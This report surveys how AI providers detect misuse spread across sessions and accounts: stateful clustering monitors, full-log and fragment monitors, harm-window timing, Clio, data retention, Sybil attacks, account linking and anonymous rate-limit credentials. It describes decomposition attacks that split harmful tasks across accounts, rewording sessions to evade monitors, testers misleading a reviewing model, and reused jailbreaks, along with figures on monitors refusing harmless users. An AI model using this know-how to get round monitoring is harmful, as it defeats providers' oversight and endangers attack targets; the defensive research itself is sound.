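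4. The monitor stores the request and its score with the cluster, removes duplicates and sorts the entries by suspicion.
5. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries, and allows or refuses it.

A cluster qualifies for review when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold and at least *k* earlier entries each exceed a minimum score. Suppose *k* is 5, the threshold is 2.5 and the minimum is 0.4. If five requests from five accounts each score 0.55, their total of 2.75 triggers a review, although none would look alarming alone. If one request scores 0.95 and four score 0.1, the total is only 1.35 and the cluster does not qualify, but the 0.95 request may trigger a review on its own.

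The reviewing model sees which session each entry came from. It is told to treat a pattern across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security contests. It is also told to ignore any instructions in the users' text, since an attacker could write a message meant for the monitor.

Comparing each request with cluster centres saves a lot of computation. In this table, *N* is the number of earlier requests, *M* the number of clusters and *d* the length of an embedding. The last column uses invented values of a million requests, 10,000 clusters and 1,000 numbers per embedding:

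| Method | Operations per new request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regroup all earlier requests | about *dN*² | 10¹⁵ |
| Compare with every earlier request | about *dN* | 10⁹ |
| Compare with cluster centres | about *dM* + *M* log *M* | 10⁷ |

Reviews have to be rare because they are expensive. If a review costs 100 times as much as a first score, reviewing 1% of requests doubles the cost of monitoring compared with first scores alone, and reviewing every request multiplies it by 101. In Brown and colleagues' tests, about 99% of requests took little longer than with an ordinary monitor, and the longer delays fell mainly on the few that went to review. Stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

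### What the stored evidence added

To test the monitor, the researchers hid simulated attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. The attacks split practice hacking tasks across accounts. The researchers compared the monitor with an ordinary one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but evaluated each session separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
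|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor caught more attacks than the ordinary monitor at similar false positive rates. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, a more sensitive setting of the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. To catch the same share of attacks, the ordinary monitor refused 9.01% of harmless conversations.

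These recall figures are generous because an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, and the attacker may already have done a lot by then. The paper also measures delay in harmful steps, counting a missed attack at its full length. The more sensitive setting reduced this delay from 37.2 steps to 25.4.

The false positive rates would also be hard to accept in a large service. In one test stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless ones. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them. Even in the busier test traffic, about 1% of conversations were harmful, and the share may be much lower in practice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the defender has to filter the traffic first so that harmless activity doesn't overwhelm the monitor.

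Large clusters trigger more reviews, even if every request in them is harmless. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score above the minimum, independently of one another, and five such requests trigger a review. A cluster of 100 harmless requests has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five, but a cluster of 1,000 has a 97% chance. On popular topics, the reviewing model then has to separate harmless requests from harmful ones almost on its own.

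Six testers who could see the scores and clusters spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. Parts of one attack sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous entries also stayed in the store long enough to cause false alarms. The final version therefore checks several nearby clusters and gives the reviewer only the most suspicious distinct entries. When testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, the monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

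The monitor also helped detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its rules. Testers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The researchers do not present this as a complete solution, because they expect that an attacker who tries hard enough to disguise the tasks can still hide some of the evidence.

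### Reading the full log or a few fragments

Some current models can read a million tokens at once, so a provider could skip the clusters and give a model the full log of a customer's sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared this approach with two others, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all three. The full-log monitor read every message in order. The second monitor judged each session separately and raised an alarm if any looked bad. The third read a store of up to 50 fragments, which a ranking method selected mainly for how surprising they were.

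Each of the two test sets had 54 scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary work, and 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals. In the first set, every attack included at least one session that looked suspicious on its own. For the second set, another model reworded suspicious sessions so that each would look harmless on its own. The harmless scenarios were the same in both sets.

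| What the model read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Store of up to 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full log was of limited help, even though the longest one took up less than 15% of the model's context. In the second set, the full-log reader found 5 of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge missed, but it missed 6 that the judge caught. Azarafrooz argues that in those six cases the many sessions that looked like authorised work outweighed the few suspicious ones, as harmless sessions do in a pooled score. Together, the three methods caught 21 of the 26 attacks.

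The fragment store had the best results on the second set, but the evidence is weak. With only 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 54% to 86% for the fragment store and 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz works for a company, Intrinsec AI, and has not released the code that selects the fragments. Claude models did both the rewording and the judging, so other models might give different results. According to the paper's text, the rewording fully cleared 14 attacks, but the tables show that the single-session judge missed 12 and caught 14.

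It is also unclear why the store helped. The longest attack scenario has 40 messages, so a store with 50 places could hold all of them if each message takes one place. In that case, the improvement might come from how the store merges and orders messages, or from the model's instructions, which were different for this method.

A model needs less computation to read a small store than a full log, but the amount also depends on how often the store changes. Model providers can reuse earlier computation for the opening part of a prompt if it stays the same, but the model would have to reprocess everything after the first change. On average, only about 44% of the store stayed in the same position from one check to the next.

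### Flags that come too early or too late

Azarafrooz scored one verdict for a whole scenario, so the results for the fragment store do not show whether an alarm would have come before the harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured timing directly, although only within single conversations. They tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and defined a harm window

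*W* = [*E*, *O*]

where *E* is the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and *O* is the action that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between these two points.

In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The window for a useful flag therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early because the agent has done nothing wrong yet, and by message 71 the attacker already has the passwords.

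These are results for harmful tasks that the user split into innocent-looking requests, with a false positive rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 94.3% | 43.3% |
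| Suspicious quotations that another model had picked out | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that judged intent was excellent by ordinary measures, scoring a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one 96% of the time, but its first flag fell inside the window in only a sixth of harmful conversations. Even the figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to choose the threshold that gave the best timing. Fixing the threshold beforehand on separate data lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average.

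Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the share counted as well timed rose by 14 to 27 points for the five monitors they tested this way. How much early flagging matters depends on what a flag does. If it starts closer monitoring, a flag during the preparations may be useful, and many of the early flags they inspected were on preparatory steps. If it ends the session, the provider is acting on weak evidence. One of 21 early flags they inspected came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

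Monitors also had trouble recognising refusals. When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to something harmful, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the conversations with most of the models tested. They seemed to react to how harmful the request sounded, even though the agent had refused it.

One language model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results in the benchmark, and other models labelled the message containing the first harmful commitment in the split tasks. Two models separately labelled 40 transcripts and chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them, so the edges of the window are uncertain.

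A harm window would be harder to define for an attack campaign that spans sessions, because the first harmful commitment might happen in one session and the final action in another, or on the attacker's own computers, where the provider can't observe it.

### Summaries after the fact

Providers can also look for patterns after conversations have ended. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, leaving out private details. The tool then groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model gives each cluster a title and description. In a test with almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

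Clio found coordinated activity that could not be seen in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were part of coordinated abuse, and removed them. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it also caught some coordinated requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

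This approach can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for, and analysts can take their time because nobody is waiting for an answer. But it cannot stop an action an agent has already taken. It also needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so Tamkin and colleagues considered it unsuitable for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio's privacy protections depend on what it is used for. For general research, it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. For safety work, Anthropic turns off both protections, because small clusters may be the ones that matter, and can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which three outside research groups used the tool,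 now called Anthropic Insights. The groups saw only categories and percentages, which protected users but made errors hard to catch, because the researchers could not check a category against its conversations.

Summaries can still reveal private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. An attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could plant chats in the data, read the resulting summaries, and recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats. A minimum cluster size offers little protection against this attack because one person can control many of the accounts.

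Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. An outside audit of its trial had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider that someone might plant chats. They think only formal privacy guarantees would be enough. Tamkin and colleagues had judged that such guarantees, including differential privacy, would be difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions.

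### How long providers keep the evidence

Monitoring across sessions requires a record of earlier requests. This conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement for business customers under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers with this arrangement. It argued in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that its classifiers can detect some misuse only by examining many requests together. By default, staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

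Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered an alternative in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, which keeps content either in storage the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Staff do not see the content, though the software still has to process it.

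Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that business customers had also objected to Anthropic's rule, and that the company was backing away from it by early September. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum in November. Eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal business applications while Anthropic introduced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

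When each customer controls its own storage, a campaign split among several customers may be harder to detect. A monitor like the one by Brown and colleagues finds similar activity in unrelated accounts by comparing everyone's requests. OpenAI mentioned coordination across accounts as a risk but did not say in its August post whether the new checks can compare one customer's content with another's.

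OpenAI also keeps its ordinary monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It can require data retention for a particular customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

A monitor with a 30-day record can combine signals only from sessions within those 30 days. The alleged Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so at a steady pace any 30 days would contain two thirds of its sessions. Under the square-root law, the pooled signal would be √(2/3), or about 82%, of the whole campaign's signal. For a year-long campaign, 30 days would contain 8% of the sessions and give 29% of the signal.

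A provider could delete the text and keep only the scores, which take up very little space and reveal less about the user. A running total for each customer could then cover years. However, a reviewer could no longer check what a suspicious user had asked for, and the provider could not rescore old requests with a better classifier. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company keeps the content for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. But these longer periods apply to flagged chats, and a distributed campaign may consist mostly of unflagged sessions.

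### Harmless users in a suspicious cluster

A cluster can put a security tester next to an attacker, because both may ask for the same things. In the design by Brown and colleagues, the verdict applies only to the current request, so a suspicious cluster does not automatically block everyone in it. But once there is enough evidence in the cluster, new requests that join it can trigger a review. A harmless user in the cluster then waits longer and is more likely to be refused. According to the reviewing model's instructions, the test policy may block legitimate defensive work.

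The first scores can also be wrong for a whole topic. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, they found clusters of false alarms about job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A monitor that adds up scores within a cluster would count repeats of the same mistake as independent evidence. The reviewing model can correct this only if it doesn't make that mistake too.

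The published figures on appeals give little idea of how often this happens. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 11% of appeals succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Some wrongly banned users may not have appealed, and many who didn't appeal may have known they had broken the rules. The figures also cover every kind of violation, so they do not show how many bans began with a suspicious cluster.

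Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's clusters alone, and that authorised staff reviewed the conversations first. Under OpenAI's system for zero data retention, staff cannot review conversations unless the customer chooses to share the content. A company that the system flags by mistake may therefore have to show OpenAI the confidential material that the arrangement was meant to protect.

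## How can a service tell that many accounts belong to one actor?

Fifty similar requests from fifty accounts may come from one person or from fifty people. A service cannot tell which from the requests alone, so it needs evidence about who is behind the accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one actor can always pose as many (a "Sybil attack"), except under conditions that no large system meets.

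Douceur studied peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store data or do calculations for one another without a central server. Such systems often keep copies of a file on several machines so that one malicious machine cannot do much damage. This protection fails if one machine uses several names and holds all the copies.

### Why one computer can pass for many

In Douceur's model, computers can identify one another only through the messages they exchange. Cryptography lets a computer prove that today's message comes from the same identity as yesterday's, but the computer can still create many identities. The only direct way for two computers to prove they are separate is to complete a task that one could not complete alone.

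A puzzle can test whether identities have separate computing power. The checking computer sends each identity a random number and asks for further values that, combined with that number, make a scrambling function's output end in a set number of binary zeros. Finding them takes trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the average work. If two identities both solve hard puzzles within the time limit, they probably have two computers' worth of processing power.

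But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to solve, so an attacker with ρ times that computer's resources can pass as ρ computers. If a cheap phone must be able to solve it, a server 500 times as fast can pass as 500 phones.

The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise a single machine can solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another. Any one-off test at sign-up has this weakness, including a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. A storage test works better because the checker can give each identity a large file to store and keep asking for random excerpts, so the space stays occupied. A monthly subscription has a similar effect, since each extra account keeps costing money.

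An attacker can still create many identities when accepted identities vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker with *q* accepted identities can vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted if the honest computers run their tests at different times. For example, if there are 1,000 honest computers and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, the attacker can pass the tests of ten computers under one name, then those of another ten under a new name, and so on, until it has 100 accepted identities.

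An AI provider has an advantage over the computers in Douceur's paper because it decides centrally whom to admit. But it can't check directly who its customers are, so it relies on banks, phone companies and governments that have checked them for other reasons. Douceur warned that such reliance can go unnoticed. For example, one storage system identified computers partly by their IP addresses, so it depended on the central allocation of those addresses. A proposed privacy feature would have largely undermined this way of identifying computers.

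Even a trusted authority has to make sure that nobody registers twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for this. In practice, the authority has to check registrations manually or in person, which can be slow and costly. It also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Linking accounts and the errors it causes

Without a perfect authority, a provider has to infer from several kinds of evidence which accounts belong together. Each kind can merge unrelated people or miss that several accounts have one owner:

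| Evidence | How it merges unrelated people | How it misses a single actor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | relatives or colleagues share a card | one actor uses several cards |
| Identity document | one employee verifies accounts for several teams | the actor borrows, buys or steals other people's identities |
| Organisation verification | independent departments belong to one university | one owner has several companies |
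| Shared infrastructure | thousands of people use one campus network or VPN | traffic passes through many networks |
| Similar behaviour | a class works on the same assignment | the accounts do different parts of one job |

The errors in the middle column directly hurt honest users. If 5,000 students share one internet address and a service allows each address 200 requests an hour, each student gets an average of one request every 25 hours. The opposite error, treating one actor's accounts as separate users, made the averages look ordinary in the account networks of 2026.

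Identity documents are harder to multiply than addresses, but how well they limit one actor depends on how often the provider accepts the same document. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification for access to some of its models in April 2025, one government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. That rule accommodates consultants and founders who work for several organisations, but anyone who wanted thousands of verified organisations within a year would need hundreds of people's documents.

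A provider that presumed, as banks do, that separately incorporated businesses are independent would miss shell companies. But if it treated all companies with a common owner as one, it could suspend an honest subsidiary for something a sister company did.

IP addresses and software fingerprints are becoming less useful for telling actors apart. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how websites use both to distinguish visitors, and how this fails for some honest people. VPN users are more likely to be blocked, and a browser's reading mode can disrupt the fingerprint. AI agents make the problem worse because many people's agents run on the same software and hardware in the same data centres. A website that blocks an attacker's agent by its IP address may block every customer of that agent's platform.

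Comparing every account with every other also produces many false links, even if the test is rarely wrong. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a billion produces 500 false links. The provider can require two kinds of evidence for each link, but the two kinds are often not independent. For example, two housemates may share both a payment card and an internet connection.

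False links can also spread. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a simple program will group all three, even though A and C have nothing in common. One false link can join two large groups of honest customers.

How a provider acts on linked accounts should therefore depend on how certain the link is. As the earlier calculation for pooled alarms showed, a group can be useful for deciding what to review even if half of its accounts are unrelated. But if the provider banned the whole group, half of the people it banned would be innocent.

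### The price of an extra account

A provider that cannot rule out extra accounts can still make them unprofitable. Let *c* be what an account costs to open and *v* what the access is worth to its owner before the provider closes it. Splitting work across *k* accounts earns

*k*(*v* − *c*)

so it pays only while *v* exceeds *c*. The cost includes fees, phone numbers, documents and the labour of signing up.

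This price also limits how far a total can grow. Someone with *M* dollars can open *M*/*c* accounts, so the earlier bound on requests across *k* keys becomes

total requests ≤ (*M*/*c*)(*b* + *rt*)

An actor with $10,000 can buy 1,000 accounts at $10 each. If each account is limited to 1,460 requests a day, the actor can make at most 1.46 million requests a day. Doubling the price of an account halves that maximum.

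Suppose an account costs $10 and gives access worth $8 a day. If the provider closes it after a week, the owner has gained $56 − $10 = $46, or $46,000 across 1,000 such accounts.

A deposit changes this without raising the price for customers who follow the rules. If each new customer deposits $60 and gets it back after 90 days in good standing, an attacker who loses the account after a week has a net loss of $14. But a deposit also makes wrongful closures more harmful. If the provider wrongly closes the accounts of 0.1% of honest customers, 100 out of every 100,000 lose $60 as well as their access.

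Limits that rise with account history reduce *v* instead. Suppose access is worth $1 a day in the first week and doubles each week until it reaches $8 a day in the fourth. These are the gains per account after subtracting the $10 cost:

| Account closed after | $8 a day from the start | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $46 | −$3 |
| 2 weeks | $102 | $11 |
| 3 weeks | $158 | $39 |
| 4 weeks | $214 | $95 |

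The rising limit makes splitting unprofitable only if the provider closes accounts within about a week. It also gives thieves a reason to steal and sell old accounts, because an account that has already reached $8 a day is worth $56 to someone who expects to lose it a week later. Honest newcomers with a large job, like Sumner's translation of Bun, have to wait or ask for an exception.

A waiting period is less effective than it seems because many accounts can wait at once. If new accounts are unusable for 30 days, someone who opens 100 a day waits 30 days for the first 100, then gets another 100 usable accounts every day. Charging during the wait would raise *c*, but honest customers would also pay for a month when they can't use their accounts. The main benefit of a waiting period is that it gives the provider 30 days to find links between the accounts before anyone can use them.

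These measures work best against harm that needs many accounts. An extra $50 per account would have added about $1.25 million to the cost of the alleged Alibaba campaign, which involved 25,000 accounts. That is a substantial sum, but a large company might well pay it, since it comes to only about 4 cents for each of the campaign's 28.8 million exchanges. To deter a harmful task that needs five accounts and is worth $10,000 to the attacker, a service would have to make each account cost more than $2,000, which few honest customers would pay.

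### Limiting use without tracking people

A service normally has to recognise a person at every visit to hold them to one allowance, but anonymous credentials remove that need. The simplest type comes from Privacy Pass, a set of standards in which an attester checks that someone is entitled to tokens, an issuer signs the tokens, and a website or other service accepts them. One organisation can have several of these roles.

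Suppose everyone may make 100 requests an hour. The attester checks a person's account and allows the issuer to sign 100 tokens for them each hour. The process for each token has four steps:

1. The person's software picks a random 32-byte string, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs the disguised string without learning the original.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original string.
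4. The service checks the signature, makes sure it has never seen the string before, and accepts the request.

The disguise can use RSA, a widely used form of cryptography. The issuer has a public number *N*, a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then *d* gives back the original. All results are remainders after division by *N*. To get a signature on a number *m*, the software picks a random *r* and sends

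*m*′ = *mr*ᵉ mod *N*

The issuer raises *mr*ᵉ to the power *d*. This turns *r*ᵉ back into *r*, so the result is *m*ᵈ*r*, and dividing by *r* leaves the signature *m*ᵈ.

This example uses numbers far too small for real use. Let *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The person wants a signature on 5, and their software picks *r* = 2. The software computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28, which the software divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, since 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28. With a different *r*, the same 7 could have stood for a different number, so the issuer cannot match the finished token to the person, even with the service's help, though it still knows how many tokens it signed for them.

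These tokens have some practical drawbacks. Each one adds about half a kilobyte of traffic when issued, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. Nobody can cancel a particular person's unused tokens, because nobody knows which ones are theirs. Using one token at two websites would let those sites link the visits.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), which replace the batch of tokens with one credential that its holder can use a fixed number of times. Each use comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the credential is valid and reveals nothing else about it. The holder can use the credential up to the limit at each of several websites without letting them link the visits.

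In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 separate tokens of a fast type. But checking each use took 0.74 milliseconds with ARC and 0.057 with the separate tokens. If someone uses the whole allowance, server time totals about 741 milliseconds with ARC and 156 with the separate tokens.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) store a balance that the service can't see. At each use, the holder proves that enough credit remains, and the service returns a new credential with a lower balance. The service can deduct more for suspicious requests. For example, if it deducts 1 for an ordinary request and 20 for a suspicious one, five suspicious requests use up a balance of 100. The service can also cut off a holder by not returning a new credential.

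ACT lets a service add up suspicion about a person without keeping a record of them. Because it adds up only scores, it misses harm that comes from combining requests that each look innocent. A holder also has to finish one request before starting the next, so the 64 copies of Claude in Sumner's project would have to take turns with one credential or use 64 credentials.

None of these systems solves the Sybil problem. They cap the total for each verified holder, so someone the attester has verified fifty times gets fifty allowances. They also prevent a monitor from pooling one person's sessions, because it can no longer tell which sessions belong to that person.

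### Standards and industry plans in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force's Privacy Pass group adopted ARC in October 2025, according to *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (IETF, 2025). The group stopped the work on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version whose unlinkability would hold against quantum computers. The companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), expired in September.

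The group cared more about unlinkability than about forgery because someone can record traffic now and analyse it later. A service can replace a signature scheme once forgery becomes possible, but it can't take back records that reveal who made past requests. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) points out that the older RSA tokens avoid this problem because their disguise would hide the original string even from a quantum computer. Patton thought such computers might arrive as early as 2029.

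Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) is also still a draft. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) lists private access to AI models among its possible uses, and Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents. *STAR* (2026) instead relies on a protected area of the server's processor and proves that users can neither exceed their limit nor be linked. The proof that users can't be linked assumes that the pattern of memory use reveals almost nothing.

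The largest industry plan is PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. It was not yet live at the end of July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*).

Mozilla (2026) sketched the design. An "Anchor" is a website or service with evidence that a person has something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. It gives the person's browser an anonymous endorsement. The browser exchanges this for a credential from a "Moderator", which sets rate limits for one or more websites and adjusts the person's access based on their behaviour. The exchange shows the Moderator that the endorsement came from one of its trusted Anchors, but not which one, because that would reveal a site the person uses.

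As a result, the Moderator must give all newcomers the same initial access, and Mozilla expects it to base that access on the weakest Anchor. If one trusted Anchor's endorsements cost $1 each, an attacker will use that Anchor, however expensive the others are. Mozilla proposes scoring Anchors by how much abuse comes from their users, with encrypted totals that don't reveal which Anchor any user has.

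### Identifying agents

An agent's identifier needs to lead back to someone responsible for the agent. Software can start new agents at almost no cost, so if identifiers name only the agent, one actor can create many of them as easily as it can create identities in Douceur's model.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets a website verify which platform operates an agent. The website can then tell a well-known company's agent from an impostor, but all the platform's users still share one identity. Cloudflare opposes extending the scheme to individual users because websites could then track them.

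In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose anonymous limits for each agent instead. This helps when only a few of a platform's many subscribers visit a given site, since a limit on the whole platform would have to be very loose. The April version used ARC for this, so the scheme may now need a different method, which the draft allows for. The scheme also rules out lists of banned agents and audits of what an agent has done, because both require recognising the agent again.

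Under PACT, an agent could carry its user's credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. The agent's operator could also vouch for it, and each website would decide whether to trust that operator. Cloudflare likewise expects the platform to act as attester for tokens that limit AI agents, with its reputation at stake if it allows too many.

### What else a provider can check

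*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) showed that when a service cannot link an attacker's identities, judging requests by their content cannot provide firm protection while keeping the rate of wrongly blocked users low.

The provider can add evidence from outside the requests, such as payment records, an account's reputation or a privacy-preserving credential. It can also ask for proof of permission. A customer who wants an agent to test a company's website for weaknesses could first prove they control the site, for example by publishing a code on it. The provider then doesn't need to know which other accounts the customer has. But requiring this proof would exclude researchers who study software they don't own, including many who find and report flaws in free software.

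Another option is to limit what people can do with the answers. The provider can run an agent's tools in a closed environment, restrict which systems those tools can reach, or release sensitive results only after a further check. These restrictions apply equally whether an actor uses one account or fifty. They work for actions on the provider's systems, but much less well for text or code that a customer can copy and use elsewhere.

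Sun and colleagues also recommend that anyone who claims success for a monitor state what unit it combines evidence across, why that unit matches the people who share the answers, and what a new identity costs. These details would make the published recall figures for monitors much easier to compare.

### Exclusion, privacy and anonymity

Stronger checks exclude some honest people, such as those without a bank card or an accepted identity document. A $60 deposit may be trivial for a company but equal to a week's food for a student. Price is therefore a bad test of intent, because it deters poor honest users before it deters rich attackers. Douceur's puzzles had a similar limit, since they had to be easy enough for the weakest computer.

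The same dispute has arisen over PACT. A critic writing on rud.is (2026) warned that PACT would disadvantage Tor users, alternative browsers, archivists and security researchers, who may have no relationship with an accepted issuer. The critic also predicted that people would collect tokens in bulk for abuse, and that the industry would respond by requiring approved hardware. Apple's Private Access Tokens already depend on Apple devices. Mozilla objects to that approach because it could make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

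Mozilla says people without an endorsement could still use a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. This reduces exclusion, but Mozilla also wrote that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. Attackers will use these alternatives too if they give the same access as an endorsement, but giving less access would mean a worse service for people without one.

Privacy matters especially for AI services because people tell them about their health, work and relationships. A provider that stores identity documents with users' conversations could expose both in one breach. The provider can reduce this risk by having another company check the documents and report only the result, although that company then learns who uses the service.

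A middle course between a named account and unlinkable tokens is a separate pseudonym for each service. A verified person would always have the same pseudonym at one provider but a different one elsewhere. *Clear Human Web* (2026), on having a person vouch for every client, cites European Commission work on pseudonyms in digital identity wallets. The three options give a provider different powers:

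| What the provider sees | Can cap a person's total | Can pool evidence from their sessions | Knows their name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinkable tokens | yes | no, except for a hidden score as in ACT | no |
| One pseudonym per service | yes | yes | no |
| Verified account | yes | yes | yes |

The caps assume that the verifier issues each person only one credential. The last column is also less certain than it looks, because the conversations themselves may reveal a name. Minutes from the IETF (2026) record a July talk on using language models to de-anonymise people online at scale. A provider could use the same methods to link accounts by writing style, but this would also link the accounts of someone who uses one for work and another for questions about an illness.

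A provider can limit these drawbacks by asking people to identify themselves only for uses where a few accounts could do serious damage, such as advanced security work. For ordinary use, a cheap account or an anonymous credential would be enough.

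## How can one budget hold across subagents and parallel runs?

Agents often go over budget without anyone trying to evade a limit. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source projects for building or running agents. Khan searched the projects' public bug reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". A report qualified if it gave a loss, described how the overspending happened, or included an admission of the problem from the developers. Of 167 candidates, 110 qualified. Besides the 63 incidents, they include 28 admissions that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 requests for one, and 5 unclear cases. Khan also sorted all 110 by mechanism:

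| Mechanism | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying something that fails | 27 |
| The software records costs wrongly or not at all | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no working cap on total spending | 12 |
| Subagents spend in parallel without a reliable common limit | 11 |
| The software silently drops settings meant for the model provider | 6 |
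| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second person who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately with the first on the mechanism (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether a report described a bug, a request or a developer's comment.

The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150 for one user. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a much larger case, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

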